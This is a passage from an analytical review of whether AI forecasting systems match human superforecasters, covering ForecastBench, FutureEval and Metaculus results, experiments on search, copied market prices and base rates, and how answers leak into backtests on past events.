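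The published numbers need one more warning. Since March 2026 the board has shown a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. To turn an adjusted score into an index, the organisers first add back the average market error across all questions:

Index = 100 × (1 − √(average market error + adjusted score))

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026, although their forecasts were the same two-year-old ones. The index fell because the average market error rose by 37%, to 0.0769. In April, Good Judgment compared the 80.3 with 75.8 for the nearest AI entry, which was correct at the time. Comparing 80.3 with an AI system's August index would greatly overstate the human lead.

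### The July 2026 parity finding

In January 2026, superforecasters led the best AI entries by 0.017 Brier points, which Bastani and colleagues equated with about a year of progress. They extrapolated that AI would reach parity in November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* later put parity at March 2027, or May 2027 when it extrapolated from Brier Index scores instead. AI reached parity before all three central estimates, but within their wide error ranges.

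On 16 July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It reported p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's entry, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equality by the usual 5% standard, but they don't prove equality, since any two forecasters would be statistically indistinguishable on few enough questions. The Institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

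Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system from a named team had done before. In August its adjusted score was −0.0220, against −0.0173 for the humans. The 0.0047 difference is small compared with the uncertainty. Dominus gives 95% intervals of −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi and −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters. Both also saw a market price with each question, and some models on the leaderboard simply copy that price.

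AI forecasters were further ahead on dataset questions. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, and the top three came from a company called Torchcast. Rankings there can change quickly. Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one of them still did in April. The Institute says its stability analysis found early rankings to be robust, and seventeen entries are harder to attribute to luck than four.

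The headline result rested on forecasts with short horizons. Cassi's entry has 10 May 2026 in its name, and Dominus found that it first passed the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June, fifty days later. The Institute made its announcement 67 days after 10 May. By then the entry's seven-day and thirty-day dataset forecasts had fallen due, but its ninety-day forecasts were not due until 8 August. Every market question in its score had resolved within those 67 days, whereas the superforecasters' score included dataset forecasts of up to a year and market questions that had taken as long as two years.

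This mismatch doesn't necessarily favour the AI forecasters. If superforecasters have a particular advantage at longer range, a fifth of their dataset score already reflects it, and Cassi's system still matched them. But the July finding is narrower than the word "parity" suggests, because it relies on a statistical model to compare AI forecasts with horizons of at most about two months to human forecasts whose horizons were often longer.

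### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial stake in the comparison. Its objections are specific enough to check, and some are stronger than others.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects most strongly to the frozen baseline, comparing the contest to a race that the superforecasters left two years ago. The comparison is a little unfair to ForecastBench. The superforecasters predicted events that were still in the future, using the news available at the time, so stopping in 2024 did not put them at a disadvantage. The baseline's age matters because it lengthens the chain of models that connects the superforecasters' questions to the current ones, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself says that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

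Another objection is that the dataset questions are no longer new. Developers now know the templates and data sources and can tailor their systems to them, whereas the superforecasters answered the questions without preparation. This objection seems sound. Some developers fit a separate correction for each source, and learning how often protest counts in ACLED rise by 10% helps a system on the benchmark but is of little use elsewhere.

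Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and without teams. The claim about teams is overstated, since they shared forecasts and discussed questions in the latter part of the exercise. But they answered once and never updated. Eight forecasters per question is also few by Good Judgment's standards, since a basic client job uses at least sixteen. A larger team would probably have scored better, so "superforecaster parity" refers to a human standard somewhat below the best available.

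Its last complaint, that the resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons, is correct, as the calendar shows.

Some of this may change, because the Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, with updated dataset questions and quantile questions. In quantile questions, forecasters give values instead of probabilities, such as the share price they think has a 10% chance of being exceeded. The results seem not to have arrived by 19 November, when *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement as the evidence for parity, although Alexander had recently talked to people at the Institute.

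A new round would restore the link between human and AI questions, but it would not lengthen the forecast horizons, because its first scores would again come from seven-day forecasts. Its human forecasters would also differ from those in earlier rounds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis.

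### FutureEval

Metaculus gives bots and Pro forecasters the same questions in the same week, which avoids the problem of comparing them on different questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a season that ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. All the questions resolved by the end of May, so none took more than five months. Typical subjects were Tesla's deliveries in the first quarter, the price of petrol in April, and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March.

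Ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions. They had three days for each, could see one another's forecasts, and could discuss the question in comments, so Good Judgment's complaint about isolated humans doesn't apply. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. They answered in the last ninety minutes of the three days, so they had slightly fresher news than a Pro who had answered on the first day and not returned.

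Metaculus picked the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer, and combined their forecasts into a team. This was a sensible precaution, because picking bots by their scores on the questions used to compare them with the Pros would have rewarded luck on those questions.

A negative head-to-head score below means that the Pros did better. The spring report covers results through spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds the latest season.

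| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6 |

The summer interval follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. A score of −20 means that the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome was typically about 82% of the probability the Pros gave it. The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons, then closed almost the whole gap sometime between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

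The Pros have still been ahead in all six comparisons. Metaculus reports that in spring the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If each team had an even chance of winning each question, and the questions were independent, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a hundred seasons. So the Pros were probably a little better on the typical question, and the bots narrowed the average gap on a smaller number where the Pros were far off.

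The bots outscored the Pros by 3.47 on numeric questions, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. Metaculus warns against reading much into such small samples. Its software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, which spares the bots the penalty for their worst answers. Humans can't submit such forecasts either, though they are presumably less likely to try.

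The scores have moved closer to zero and become less scattered. The width of the confidence intervals implies that the standard deviation of the score on a single question fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026. The two teams' forecasts had become more similar, which could be because the bots improved, the Pros started to consult AI, or the questions were easier.

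Settling who is ahead by running more seasons would take years. With a standard deviation of 18 points, 99 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a lead of about 4.5 points. For the same chance of detecting a real lead of 1.25 points, about 1,300 questions would be needed, or thirteen seasons. Metaculus runs three seasons a year, so this would take more than four years, and the bots would have changed completely by then.

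The near tie also held only for a team of the best bots. When Wilson combined all 274 summer bots, their score against the Pros fell to −12.08. Individually, four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine of ten in the spring.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is the platform's most popular tournament for humans. Bots may enter but can't win prizes. The tournament is less controlled than FutureEval because entrants choose how many questions to answer.

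A bot's rank can be misleading when entrants choose which questions to answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence up to May, reports that a Metaculus bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the Spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. But most entrants answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them, the bot was also 33rd, in the lower half.

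Specialised systems did much better. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports that Preseen's AI forecaster came third in the spring Cup. He also published standings for the Summer 2026 Cup from 20 August, eight days before the autumn Cup began. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two humans with 621 and 588, then systems from Cassi and Mantic with 557 and 533. AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. In November, Alexander counted the Cup among the contests in which AI equals or beats top human performance.

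His summary seems fair for the leading systems as a group, but less so for any one of them. With over a thousand entrants, coming first takes a lot of luck as well as skill. Five AI systems in the top ten is better evidence than one in first place, although the luck of systems that use the same underlying models will tend to be correlated.

The Cup also shows how AI systems can do research on such questions that a human would find tedious. De Neufville describes how Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDF files from Ethiopia's election board for one question, and followed the Pope's travels through Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. This is an advantage in forecasting an election whose results are already coming in, but less of one for a question about 2036, because most of the documents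 worth reading don't exist yet.

### Beyond a few months

FutureEval is the best evidence that AI forecasters have caught up with humans, because both answered the same questions at nearly the same time. The questions cover politics, economics, technology and other subjects, so the result reflects more than skill with share prices. The longest possible horizon in the spring season was under five months. The autumn Metaculus Cup is scheduled to run from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, which allows a horizon of at most 126 days.

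Two forecasters can agree about the next few months and disagree completely about the next decade, as in the example of the treaty risk that doubles every year. Equal scores in these tournaments therefore don't even show that AI and human forecasters would make similar long-range forecasts.

ForecastBench is the only one of the three that has stored long-range forecasts, and they cover only some types of question. Its fixed horizons of three, five and ten years apply only to dataset questions, such as whether a share price or a protest count will have risen by a given date. For market questions, the platform that wrote the question sets how long it runs. In ten years the benchmark will therefore show which forecasters best predicted data series, but it may contain few long-range forecasts of unprecedented events.

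The first three-year forecasts resolve on 21 July 2027. ForecastBench's original grant funded its upkeep until at least the middle of that year, so scoring the longer forecasts will require further funding. The first three-year comparison will be between human forecasters and AI models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored well below the superforecasters at short range. Cassi's entry of May 2026, which matched the superforecasters at short range, cannot receive a three-year score until May 2029.

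## Experiments on search, copied prices, base rates and time to resolution

Researchers can test part of the skill claim, that short-resolution and long-resolution questions require different abilities, without waiting until 2029. They can measure how much accuracy an AI forecaster loses without its search engine or the market price. Existing experiments show that AI forecasters depend heavily on recent news and on prices. The experiments also show that some models forecast much better than others from the same information, so the skill involves more than finding facts. Very few experiments measure whether these results change as the horizon grows, and the only one that extends to five years is about company accounts.

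### Removing search

The most detailed tests of search come from Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster. This system runs ten agents on each question and averages their forecasts. A supervisor settles disagreements between the agents, and its forecast replaces the average if its confidence is high. Platt scaling with a power of about 1.73 then moves the forecast away from 50%, for example from 60% to 67%. Alur and colleagues took this power from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to their test questions.

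To isolate the effect of search, they switched off the supervisor and the Platt scaling and ran the system on 498 ForecastBench questions. In the one-shot version, the model wrote three queries and had to forecast from the results. In the repeated version, it could keep searching. They tried two commercial search services, labeled A and B.

| Search method | Brier score with service A | Brier score with service B |
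|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 | 0.1230 |
| One-shot search | 0.1174 | 0.1217 |
| Repeated search | 0.1140 | 0.1182 |

The choice of search service mattered about as much as being able to search more than once. One-shot search with the weaker service was barely better than no search, which may explain why Karger and colleagues had earlier found no benefit from adding news. Even the best search setup improved the score by only 0.009, probably in part because most of these questions concern data series, where recent news adds little.

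The effect was much larger in a live test. On seven nights in August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the system on 250 open prediction markets, with the prices hidden. By 26 August, at most eleven days after the forecasts, 64 of the markets had closed. On those, the system's Brier score was 0.1002 with search and 3.6 times as large without it, at 0.3609. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

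A score of 0.36 means a typical forecast missed by about 60 percentage points. The choice of markets probably made the score worse. Deadline questions can close early only if they resolve Yes, so a sample of markets that closed within days is likely to contain many recent surprises. A model such as o3, whose training data ends in May 2024, would have forecast as if the world had not changed in the fifteen months since.

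For markets that were still open, Alur and colleagues could compare the forecasts only with market prices. Removing search raised the average squared gap between them from 0.0522 to 0.0910. If the prices were the true probabilities, that increase of 0.039 would equal the expected loss of accuracy. On the markets that closed quickly, the loss was 0.261, nearly seven times as large.

Of these experiments, that comparison comes closest to measuring how the value of news changes with the horizon, and its result is in the direction the skill claim predicts. The evidence is weak, though, because market prices aren't true probabilities, 64 markets is a small sample, and the quick group consists of markets that happened to close early, not markets with early deadlines.

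### Same facts, different models

A large drop in performance when search is removed doesn't show that a system lacks judgement, because good judgement also needs facts. A superforecaster just back from fifteen months at sea would also forecast badly before catching up on the news. To test judgement, an experimenter has to give different forecasters the same facts.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues ran a test of this kind at the forecasting company FutureSearch (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026). Their software generated 1,499 questions from news articles and company reports. In late October 2025, GPT-5 researched each question on the web, and three models then gave probabilities based on GPT-5's notes. All the questions resolved by the end of December, so the longest horizon was about ten weeks.

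Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 scored 0.149, and GPT-5 Mini scored 0.155. About 29% of the questions resolved Yes, so a constant forecast of 29% would have scored 0.206. The models were given identical facts, so the choice of model changed the score by up to 0.021. Nearly all of that difference was in discrimination, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.085 and GPT-5 Mini 0.067, so recalibrating GPT-5 Mini could not have closed the gap. Gemini 3 Pro was released after the research was done, and it made its forecasts later than the other models, with a false date given as the current one. This leaves a small chance of leakage, though the model had no search tool at that stage.

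The same team also kept the model the same and gave it more research. For 500 of the questions, GPT-5 researched and forecast several smaller questions related to the main one. With this material, Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Some of the gain may have come from fresher news, since the extra research took place two days later.

Prophet Arena, a live benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), also gives every model the same news sources and current prices from the prediction market Kalshi. Among the five models the paper highlights, Brier scores ranged from 0.184 for GPT-5 to 0.219 for Llama 4 Scout. A language model also graded the forecasters' written reasoning from 1 to 5, and human graders largely agreed with its grades on a sample of 170. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both got 3.66 for extracting evidence. For combining the evidence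 into an argument, GPT-5 got 4.14 and Gemini got 3.19.

So the better models use the news in some way that weaker models don't. More research still helps, and the Metaculus tournaments suggest that it has begun to help more. Metaculus' own bots, which rely on one news service, had placed in the top ten in all five earlier seasons, but none did in spring 2026. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research services at once and took screenshots of the web pages that would resolve each question. Metaculus declines to credit any particular feature for the win, which seems right given that this is only one winner.

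### Copied market prices

A market price gives a forecaster other people's news and judgement in a single number. ForecastBench includes the price in the prompt for each market question on its main leaderboard. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

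The exact matches are much stronger evidence of copying than the correlation, since a superb forecaster would also agree closely with an accurate market. The copied prices also scored well. GPT-4.5 ranked first among the models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones, even though the prices it copied were about ten days old.

When every model can copy market prices, the scores also understate progress. The best models' scores on market questions improved by 0.015 Brier points a year on the leaderboard that shows prices, and by 0.036 a year on the one that hides them. Bastani and colleagues consider the second figure a more accurate measure of the models' ability.

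The Forecasting Research Institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without, and Dominus analysed 2,916 such pairs. The models' median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price (always answering 50% scores 50) and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, slightly better than the models did. These models had no search tools, so they are a poor guide to the systems at the top of the leaderboard.

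### Whether anyone beats the price

Dominus also tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market, using ForecastBench's own scoring rule, and linked the code. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. Dominus concludes that no entry demonstrably beats the price it was shown, but the test doesn't quite support that, because it compares the entries with a different price from the one they were shown.

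ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from ten days before their forecasts are due, but it scores them against the price on the due date. Across 3,175 questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. A forecaster could therefore improve on the price she saw by 0.007 and still count as worse than the market. Cassi's entry beat the newer price by 0.022 on average. If the difference between the two prices was typical for the questions Cassi answered, the entry beat the older price by about 0.030.

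With 527 entries, a few will beat the market by luck, so after correction for multiple tests the best entry would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001 to be significant. Cassi's was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017. Dominus argues that readers can accept these two p-values without the correction because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. This is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less fair for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's entry for ranking so high on largely the same data.

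Dominus computed the p-values by resampling individual questions, which treats them as independent. Shocks that affect several questions at once would make the true uncertainty larger. The superforecasters probably beat the price they saw, and Cassi's system may well have too, but the evidence that anyone else did is weak.

A simpler and more reliable comparison by Dominus uses the older price. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than someone who submitted that price unchanged. The comparison doesn't account for luck, but luck can't change the overall result much when about three-quarters of the entries failed to beat the price.

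It is unclear how many of them copied the market price. One anonymous entry near the top was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. But many market questions are nearly settled, and on those it is easy to come close to the price without copying it. One of the superforecasters also used the price, writing that 36% seemed about right.

Alur and colleagues varied search and prices together on 76 market questions, which shows whether one can replace the other.

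| | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Repeated search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Search improved the score by 0.031 when the price was hidden and by 0.028 when it was shown. Access to prices therefore seems to have reduced the effect of search only slightly, although Alur and colleagues conclude that the reduction was strong. On these questions the system found information that the price didn't contain, and with search it beat the price's score of 0.096 even without seeing the price.

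Busier markets were harder to beat. On 322 markets with at least 5,000 contracts traded, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111. A blend that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone. Blending in a forecaster that only copied the market price would not have improved the score. Both tests used past events, so leakage may have improved the system's results a little.

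Prophet Arena gives a less favourable result. In an experiment on 100 of its events, models that saw only prices did almost as well on average as models that saw prices and news. The news helped more in politics than in sport or entertainment, and about three-quarters of the benchmark's events are about sport.

A forecaster may find no useful market price for a ten-year question about a treaty, because few people will tie up money for that long to bet on it. If a system copies prices on sixty-day questions, its score measures how accurate the markets are over sixty days and doesn't show how well the system would forecast without a price.

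### Base rates and the status quo

Almost all of Metaculus' in-house bots get the same advice to favour the status quo, so comparing them can't show how much the advice helps. But there is plenty of evidence that it suits the questions. In the question set by Bosse and colleagues, many questions asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months. These almost always resolved No, because governments and bodies like the European Union work slowly.

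A forecaster could conclude from this that announced plans rarely happen, or only that they rarely happen within three months. Suppose each announced plan has a 3% chance of completion in any month. The cumulative-risk formula then gives 8.7% of plans complete after three months and 97% after ten years. A forecaster who always says 5% scores only about 0.001 Brier points worse than the ideal forecast on the three-month question, but 0.85 points worse on the ten-year question.

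The models in this test gave too little weight to the status quo. Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. A bias of that size adds between 0.006 and 0.016 to the Brier score. At the upper end, telling a model how often questions in this set resolve Yes could improve its score about as much as replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro. Metaculus' yes-or-no questions also resolve Yes about 30% of the time, so telling a model the base rate would help there too.

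This is the clearest case of a base rate used as a shortcut. The 29% reflects how people and programs write forecasting questions and how soon they set the deadlines, so it isn't evidence about treaties or vaccines. Using a base rate takes skill when the forecaster has to choose which past events resemble the one in question and adjust their frequency for the time allowed. For the treaty, she would have to decide whether to count all arms-control talks or only those between rivals in a technological race, and find out how long the successful ones took. Readers of a leaderboard can't distinguish her from a forecaster who relies on the 29% if both mostly answer No.

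*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) compared six models with a constant forecast on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The constant forecast gave every question the same probability, the share of test questions that resolved Yes. The models saw only the question, not news or prices. The results below are for questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025.

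| Model | Brier score | Improvement on the constant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

The constant forecast has a small unfair advantage because nobody could have known the exact share of Yes outcomes beforehand. A guess that was five percentage points off would score only 0.0025 worse. A more serious problem is that Li and colleagues describe these questions as falling after the Claude models' training cutoffs, but their own list includes cutoffs as late as January 2026. Of the four models, only Opus 4.1 has a cutoff, March 2025, that clearly came before the questions. It also had the best score, so recall of known outcomes probably didn't help the others much.

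A model can also beat a constant forecast without any insight into individual events. Suppose that half the questions are about weather and resolve Yes 10% of the time, and the other half are about politics and resolve Yes 40% of the time. A constant forecast of 25% scores 0.1875. Forecasting 10% for every weather question and 40% for every politics question scores 0.165. That improvement of 0.0225 is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved, so the Claude models' lead could come largely from using slightly finer base rates.

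Newer Claude models were no better than older ones here, and Opus 4.6 was significantly worse than Opus 4.1. When Bosse and colleagues gave models research notes, the newest model clearly did best. The two studies used different models and questions, so the contrast is only suggestive. A plausible explanation is that recent progress has mainly improved how models use evidence and has done little to improve the guesses they make without it.

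### Accuracy as resolution approaches

Prophet Arena collects several forecasts on each event, each one halfway between the previous forecast and the closing time. An event that closes in sixteen days gets forecasts at sixteen, eight, four and two days before the close, and so on. Yang and colleagues found that several leading models were more accurate than the market well before resolution, but the market improved faster as resolution approached and overtook them. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and all the events resolved before 11 October, so its live forecasts had horizons of about ten weeks at most.

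Relative to the market, the AI forecasters did worst in the final hours, when news matters most. If they owed their success to reacting quickly to news, they should have done best then. But the set-up put them at a disadvantage, because they relied on a single search by an older model, GPT-4o, while traders could watch the match. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded forecasts from the last three hours when ranking the models. In that ranking, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error.

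Slow news can't be the only reason for the late losses, since the models were given the latest prices and could have tied with the market by copying them. Yang and colleagues also found that the models' forecasts were more cautious than the market's. If the price is 97%, a model forecasts 85%, and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.0009 and the model's is 0.0225. Prices move towards 0% or 100% as an event nears its end, so caution widens the gap between the models' error and the market's.

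Caution could also explain part of the models' early lead. The market's prices were less well calibrated than the best models' forecasts, with an average calibration error of 0.069 compared with 0.042 for GPT-5. A forecaster who moves an erratic price towards 50% will often beat it without knowing anything about the event. Betting according to GPT-5's forecasts would have lost about six cents on the dollar, which doesn't suggest much foresight. The early lead is still evidence against the simplest version of the skill claim, that AI forecasters only find news, but it is weak evidence that they can predict far ahead.

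Removing search also lengthens a model's horizon, in a sense, because the model has to forecast from its knowledge cutoff. Claude Opus 4.1's knowledge ended in March 2025, so the events in the Polymarket test were at least three months ahead, and it beat the constant forecast. The Qwen models' knowledge ended in October 2023, so the same events were at least twenty months ahead, and neither model reliably beat the constant forecast. The Qwen models are also weaker, so the longer horizon may not be the cause. Models also learn some later news from the questions themselves. For example, a model asked whether a particular ceasefire will last learns that there is a ceasefire.

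### Long series of numbers

*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to continue 10,000 series of numbers, such as electricity use and road traffic. It divided each forecaster's error by that of a naive seasonal forecast, which repeats the last complete cycle, so a value above 1 means the forecaster did worse than simple repetition. The results seem at first to show that performance declines sharply with horizon.

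| Forecaster | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, past data only | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, past data only | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 |
| TimesFM-3, past data only | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with facts about the future | 0.417 | 0.727 | 0.782 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with facts about the future | 0.538 | 1.077 | 1.147 |
| MoiraiAgent, with facts about the future | 0.398 | 0.623 | 0.603 |

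Given only past data, both language models beat simple repetition on short series and lost to it on longer ones. TimesFM-3, a model built for number series, beat repetition at all lengths. Length here is the number of values, so a long forecast can cover less time than a short one. A long forecast of 720 values at five-minute intervals covers two and a half days, while a short forecast of 30 daily values covers a month. No forecast in the benchmark extends more than 30 days ahead.

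The language models also often returned the wrong number of values. GPT-5.6 Sol returned the right number in only about 40% of the medium and long cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in about 2%. Liu and colleagues cut or padded the rest to fit. In another condition, they told the models the main features of the future values, such as their range and the timing of sudden jumps. Claude still did worse than simple repetition on the longer series, so a lack of foresight can't explain that result.

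MoiraiAgent combines GPT-5.6 Sol with a time-series model and the ability to run code. It always returned the right number of values, and it was slightly more accurate on long series than on medium ones. Much of the apparent decline with horizon therefore comes from making a language model write out hundreds of numbers directly, which isn't required when forecasting a single probability for an event such as a treaty.

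### Five years of company accounts

*Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (Johnson, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the longest horizon of these comparisons, at 20 quarters. It tested forecasts of 78 items in American companies' accounts, such as revenue and debt. The forecasters saw three years of past accounts and the company's industry, but not its name. The main measure was R², the share of the variation in later changes that a forecast explains. Always predicting the average change gives an R² of zero.

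The language models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Opus, the best of them, had an R² of 32.5% one quarter ahead and 7.8% 20 quarters ahead. The R² of Forma, a very small model trained on accounts from 1971 to 2001, fell only from 38.0% to 23.7%, so its lead over Opus grew from 5.5 to 15.9 percentage points. The language models' training data probably covered the test years, 2010 to 2024, so any leakage should have helped them.

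The decline overstates how badly the language models did, because R² is based on squared errors and so favours forecasts of the average outcome over the typical one. If a company's profit in five years has a 90% chance of being $100 million and a 10% chance of being $1 billion, the typical outcome is $100 million but the average is $190 million. Nobody had told the language models which to give, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that they gave typical outcomes. On absolute error, which favours the typical outcome, the models scored between 0.362 and 0.368, close to the 0.348 of a version of Forma trained for that measure.

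The test also withheld names and news, the information language models are best at using, so the models couldn't know that a company had a new drug or a failing product. The result therefore shows that general-purpose models are poor at extrapolating anonymous companies' accounts over five years, but not that they would be poor at judging a treaty.

Two conventional methods in the study beat Forma at one quarter but did worse at longer horizons. On the full set of companies, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had an R² of 39.8% at one quarter, against 39.0% for Forma. Forma was ahead from the third quarter on, and at 20 quarters it led by 22.5% to 19.3%. The other method, an earlier system for forecasting accounts, later fell well behind. A leaderboard that scored only the first quarter would have ranked both methods above Forma, despite Forma's better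 forecasts at longer horizons. This is direct evidence that the transfer claim can be true, but it comes from statistical models forecasting accounts, not language models forecasting world events.

ForecastBench could provide a similar comparison for events. Its leaderboard separates dataset questions from market questions but doesn't separate horizons. But the individual forecasts are public, and those from July 2024 include forecasts by superforecasters and AI models on the same dataset questions at horizons from a week to a year. There are only about 100 superforecaster forecasts at each horizon. Detecting a Brier gap of 0.02 requires 350 questions, and by the same calculation, 100 forecasts could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.037 or more. The superforecasters' overall lead over the best AI system that year was 0.026, so a real change in their lead between a week and a year would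 be easy to miss.

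## Backtests on past events and how the answers leak

A backtest seems to remove the need to wait for questions to resolve. An evaluator could set the forecast date to January 2016, ask an AI forecaster for the chance that two rival powers will sign a treaty by January 2026, and score the answer the same afternoon. With enough backtest questions, she could rank the same systems on sixty-day and ten-year forecasts and settle the transfer claim within a week.

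The test works only if nothing from after January 2016 reaches the forecaster. Later information can get in through the choice of questions, the search engine and the model's training text. All three leaks tend to be worse the earlier the forecast date.

### Questions selected because they have resolved

A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only as Yes. A model that knows it is in a backtest can therefore sometimes work out the answer, because a question that has resolved before its deadline must have resolved Yes. Paleka and colleagues show that similar reasoning can give a No. In 2021 it was sensible to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that gets this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that she did not, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

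Published test sets contain such giveaways. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including some with much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the set had resolved early in this way. The share was at least 10% in another set, *PROPHET* (Tao and colleagues, 2025). If a forecaster scores 0.20 on ordinary questions and gets every giveaway right with certainty, a 10% share improves its average to 0.18. That gain of 0.02 is nearly as large as the superforecasters' lead of 0.026 over the best AI system in 2024.

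Long deadlines make the problem much worse. Suppose someone wrote 1,000 independent questions about treaties in December 2021, each with a ten-year deadline and a 2% chance per year of resolving Yes. About 183 will eventually resolve Yes. By December 2026, about 96 will have resolved, all of them Yes. A backtest built from the resolved questions would give a perfect score to a forecaster who always said 100%.

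Evaluators can fix this by using a question only once they could have checked every possible outcome, which usually means waiting for the deadline. They would then leave the 2021 treaty questions out of the test until December 2031.

### Questions written afterwards from the news

Old questions from forecasting platforms are scarce, and many are useless, such as whether a user will lift weights today. Some researchers therefore have a language model write questions from old news articles. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduced a benchmark built this way, Daily Oracle. For each day from January 2020 to December 2024, a model read six articles and wrote yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions that the articles answered. Filtering left 31,510 questions.

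News articles mostly report things that happened. One Daily Oracle question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a specific block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a forecaster who knows the questions are written from news articles should answer Yes. Dai and colleagues told the model generating the questions to write one with the answer Yes and one with the answer No for each article. This balances the totals, but the two kinds of question can still look different.

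Paleka and colleagues tested for such differences with DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021. They trained it on earlier Daily Oracle questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, while always giving the same answer would get 50%. Its accuracy was only 55% on Metaculus questions and 59% on questions from the platform Manifold. A general-purpose model may not find the same shortcuts, because DeBERTa had trained on the same kind of question, but a high score on Daily Oracle doesn't require foresight.

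Backtests also leave out some questions. If a company closes in early 2025, reporters soon stop writing about it, and a question writer who works from later news is unlikely to ask about its third-quarter revenue. The correct answer, zero, would have surprised most forecasters in 2024. More companies close in five years than in two months, so a long backtest would omit more of these surprises.

### Search results from after the forecast date

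Forecasters need news, so evaluators usually let a backtested system search the web with a date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They set the filter to the day each question opened, collected roughly 100 pages per question, and had a language model grade each page for information from after that day.

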